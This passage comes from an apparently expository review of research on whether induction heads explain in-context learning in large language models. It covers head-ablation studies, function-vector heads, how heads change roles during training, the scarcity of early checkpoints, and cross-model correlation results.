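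The drop for small models with MLPs reflects a problem with removing heads. In-context learning in an attention-only model is essentially a sum of contributions from the heads, but in a model with MLPs, removing a head can also disrupt an MLP that relies on the head's output. The damage then no longer measures the head's own contribution.

These overall ratings take the strongest argument in each case. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, the researchers rate only the timing evidence "medium". They rate the smeared-key experiment "weak" and have no results from removing heads in these models. They say their examples of heads that translate or match patterns make the claim plausible, and they call the extrapolation from small models an analogy. They give their analysis of how the circuit works no rating for this claim.

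The "medium" rating for the strong hypothesis in large models therefore depends on timing alone, and those models have one or two checkpoints near the phase change. The researchers give timing the same rating in small and large models, although they can follow the change closely only in the small ones. A lower rating for large models would be easier to defend.

### The same score at every size

After the phase change, every model with more than one layer has about 0.4 nats of in-context learning, whether it has two layers or 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found this puzzling, since larger models are better at almost everything else.

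To check whether this result depended on the choice of tokens 50 and 500, they compared the loss at the last position, token 8,192, with the loss at various earlier ones. The amount of in-context learning still varied only slightly between models. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage over small models within the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes improve by roughly the same amount.

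The following made-up losses show how this works:

| Position | Small model | Large model | Large model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Token 10 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Token 50 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Token 500 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The in-context learning score uses only the last two rows, and it is 0.4 nats for both models. But the large model's predictions improve much more over the first ten tokens, partly because it has learned more about the world and can identify what a text is about from fewer words. The score leaves out this early gain, which is the main difference between large and small models in how their predictions improve with context. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models use context in the same way.

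It is also weak evidence that one model uses context in the same way throughout training. Suppose a text mentions the Eiffel Tower twice. Early in training, a model may need to copy "Tower" the second time. Later, once it has learned the phrase, it predicts "Tower" both times, so copying adds nothing. The total would still be 0.4 nats if copying supplied 0.35 just after the phase change and 0.2 at the end of training, with other mechanisms supplying the rest.

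Olsson and colleagues find it mysterious that two opposing trends balance so exactly. Larger and better-trained models have more capacity for in-context learning, but they start from a lower loss, so each further improvement should be harder. They suggest that general knowledge and the information a model gets from context may hardly overlap. General knowledge can't predict the surname of a new character in a novel, but any model that can copy can predict it the second time it appears. Copying would then improve every model's predictions by about the same amount, and the constant score would mainly reflect how much unpredictable material ordinary texts repeat.

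This is probably the simplest explanation, and it fits the HAPAX finding that the jump comes mostly from tokens a model can copy. It would mean copying still matters for the score in large models, but it wouldn't show that the same heads do the copying or that copying explains abilities the score doesn't measure.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* gives an example of how the score can mislead. Ferdinand Kapl and three colleagues trained an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters and a "looped" one that runs eight of its 28 layers twice, both on the same 100 billion tokens. The looped model's loss fell more between token 50 and later positions, so by this measure it was better at in-context learning. But it improved more because it started from worse predictions, and its loss was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the 4,096-token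 context.

The timing evidence is therefore stronger for the phase change than for the end of training. In large models, the phase change happens in the first 1% to 2% of training. For the rest of training, the main evidence that the mechanism stays the same is a constant score, but the score could stay constant even if the mechanism changed.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in fully trained models. They studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

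Function-vector heads carry information about the task that a prompt demonstrates. To find them, the researchers ran a model on prompts with ten worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. If putting a head's recorded output back into the model made the correct answer more likely, the head got a high function-vector score.

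Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate groups. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many heads with high induction scores therefore also removes some function-vector heads, which could make induction heads look more important than they are.

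Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with an average, and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. When they chose heads only by score, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random ones. They then repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. This time, in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially.

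In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the difference grew with model size. This is direct evidence that results from small models don't extrapolate smoothly to large ones, at least for few-shot tasks.

The method somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected those heads for their effect on few-shot tasks and induction heads for their attention on random tokens. They used different tasks for selection and testing, but a head that helps with one few-shot task is likely to help with others. This bias could explain why function-vector heads matter more in this test, but it doesn't obviously explain why the difference grows with model size.

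In models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads did, but the difference shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. The small-model result is surprising because Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Yin and Steinhardt tested models with MLPs and did not remove induction heads that also had top function-vector scores.

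Kapl and colleagues investigated why the two measures disagree by removing 9% of the heads from their 3-billion-parameter models and measuring how much the loss rose at each position. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then mostly levelled off. The increase from removing induction heads kept growing as the text went on, but in the ordinary model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more even late in the text. The score is the difference between the losses at tokens 50 and 500, so an increase that is about equal at both cancels out. The score can therefore rank induction heads first even in a model whose predictions depend more on other heads.

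### Heads that change their role

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after 2.1 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or after 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Function-vector heads also appeared later than induction heads in the models that Kapl and colleagues trained.

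Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, and then rose gradually for the rest of training. Induction heads may therefore produce the first improvement, while function-vector heads produce more of the later ones. The evidence about timing is loose, though, because there were only eight checkpoints per model.

Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. One head in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, first became an induction head, and its induction score then fell as its function-vector score rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

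One proposed explanation is that a head learns to copy first and later replaces copying with something more useful. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The other is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided between the two. In that case, pure function-vector heads should matter less, but removing them still hurts few-shot accuracy considerably.

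The researchers suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. The HAPAX experiment comes close to this. Its results suggest that models don't need to develop strong induction heads before they can learn abstractive tasks, though a weaker form of induction could still have served as that earlier step.

The heads that perform induction can change during training even when the model keeps the ability. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters in total. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct token at least 50 times its baseline attention on random text. In each model, of all the heads that were among the first to pass this test or passed it at the end of training, only about a third were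 in both groups.

In OLMo, this was because new heads joined. In the other two models, strong early heads also stopped performing induction. Removing three of these heads from Pythia lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed but had no clear effect at the end of training. Some of OLMoE's former induction heads came to contribute to induction in another way, by finding the earlier copy of the current token.

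These results support part of the case for continuity, since the models could still perform induction hundreds of billions of tokens later. But they come from one training run per model and from tests on random tokens. They don't show how much induction contributed to predictions on ordinary text.

A large model can also be grown from a small one, so that some of its circuits descend directly from the small model's. Kapl and colleagues started one of their 3-billion-parameter models with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle layers until it had 36. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from two heads in the four-layer model. This model also relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, so it doesn't show how large models usually develop.

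Other ways of using context appear much later. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) tracked retrieval heads, which fetch specific information from earlier in the context, in 45 checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model. Their number stayed at about 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), an OLMo-2 model with a billion parameters could already copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint tested, 21 billion tokens into training. Not until between 315 and 839 billion tokens had it learned to avoid copying when no label in the prompt was repeated, and it began to retrieve labels by class later still. Both studies follow single training runs, but they show that models keep changing how they use context long after the phase change ends.

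### The shortage of early checkpoints

Researchers who don't train their own models depend on published checkpoints, and few model families have enough early ones. Pythia is among the best, with checkpoints from the first step, but it has only one between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at 4.2 billion. That is no better than the coverage for the full-scale Anthropic models. In Xu's study, the earliest OLMo 1B checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens and the earliest OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion, by which point OLMoE had already formed induction heads.

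Newer training runs don't necessarily have enough early checkpoints either. Kapl and colleagues tracked both prefix-matching scores and the in-context learning score during training, both of which are needed to test co-occurrence. But they generally saved their 3-billion-parameter models only every 2,000 steps, or about 4.7 billion tokens, so again only one checkpoint falls in the window. A better test would need dozens of checkpoints in the first 10 billion tokens. Such a run could stop very early, since 10 billion tokens is only about 0.3% of the 3 trillion used to train OLMo 1B.

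Comparing finished models avoids the problem. If induction heads determine how much models learn from context, models with stronger induction heads should gain more from it. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) compared eight small open models and found a positive rank correlation of 0.57 between a model's highest induction score and its gain from context. This isn't statistically significant (p = 0.139), because with so few models the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual threshold.

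The result is therefore compatible with a strong relationship or with none. The induction scores were also all between 0.87 and 0.98, so there was little variation to compare. And if models of every size gain about the same amount from context, as Olsson and colleagues found, a causal effect might not produce a correlation across models.

Saldaña Ulloa also removed the top induction head from each model and compared the damage with that from removing 24 random heads. Removing the induction head clearly reduced in-context learning in one OPT and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models, perhaps because other heads can take over when one is missing. Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage or more. Since the test was an artificial copying task, which should favour induction heads, even the clear effects are weak evidence of how these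 models use context in ordinary text.
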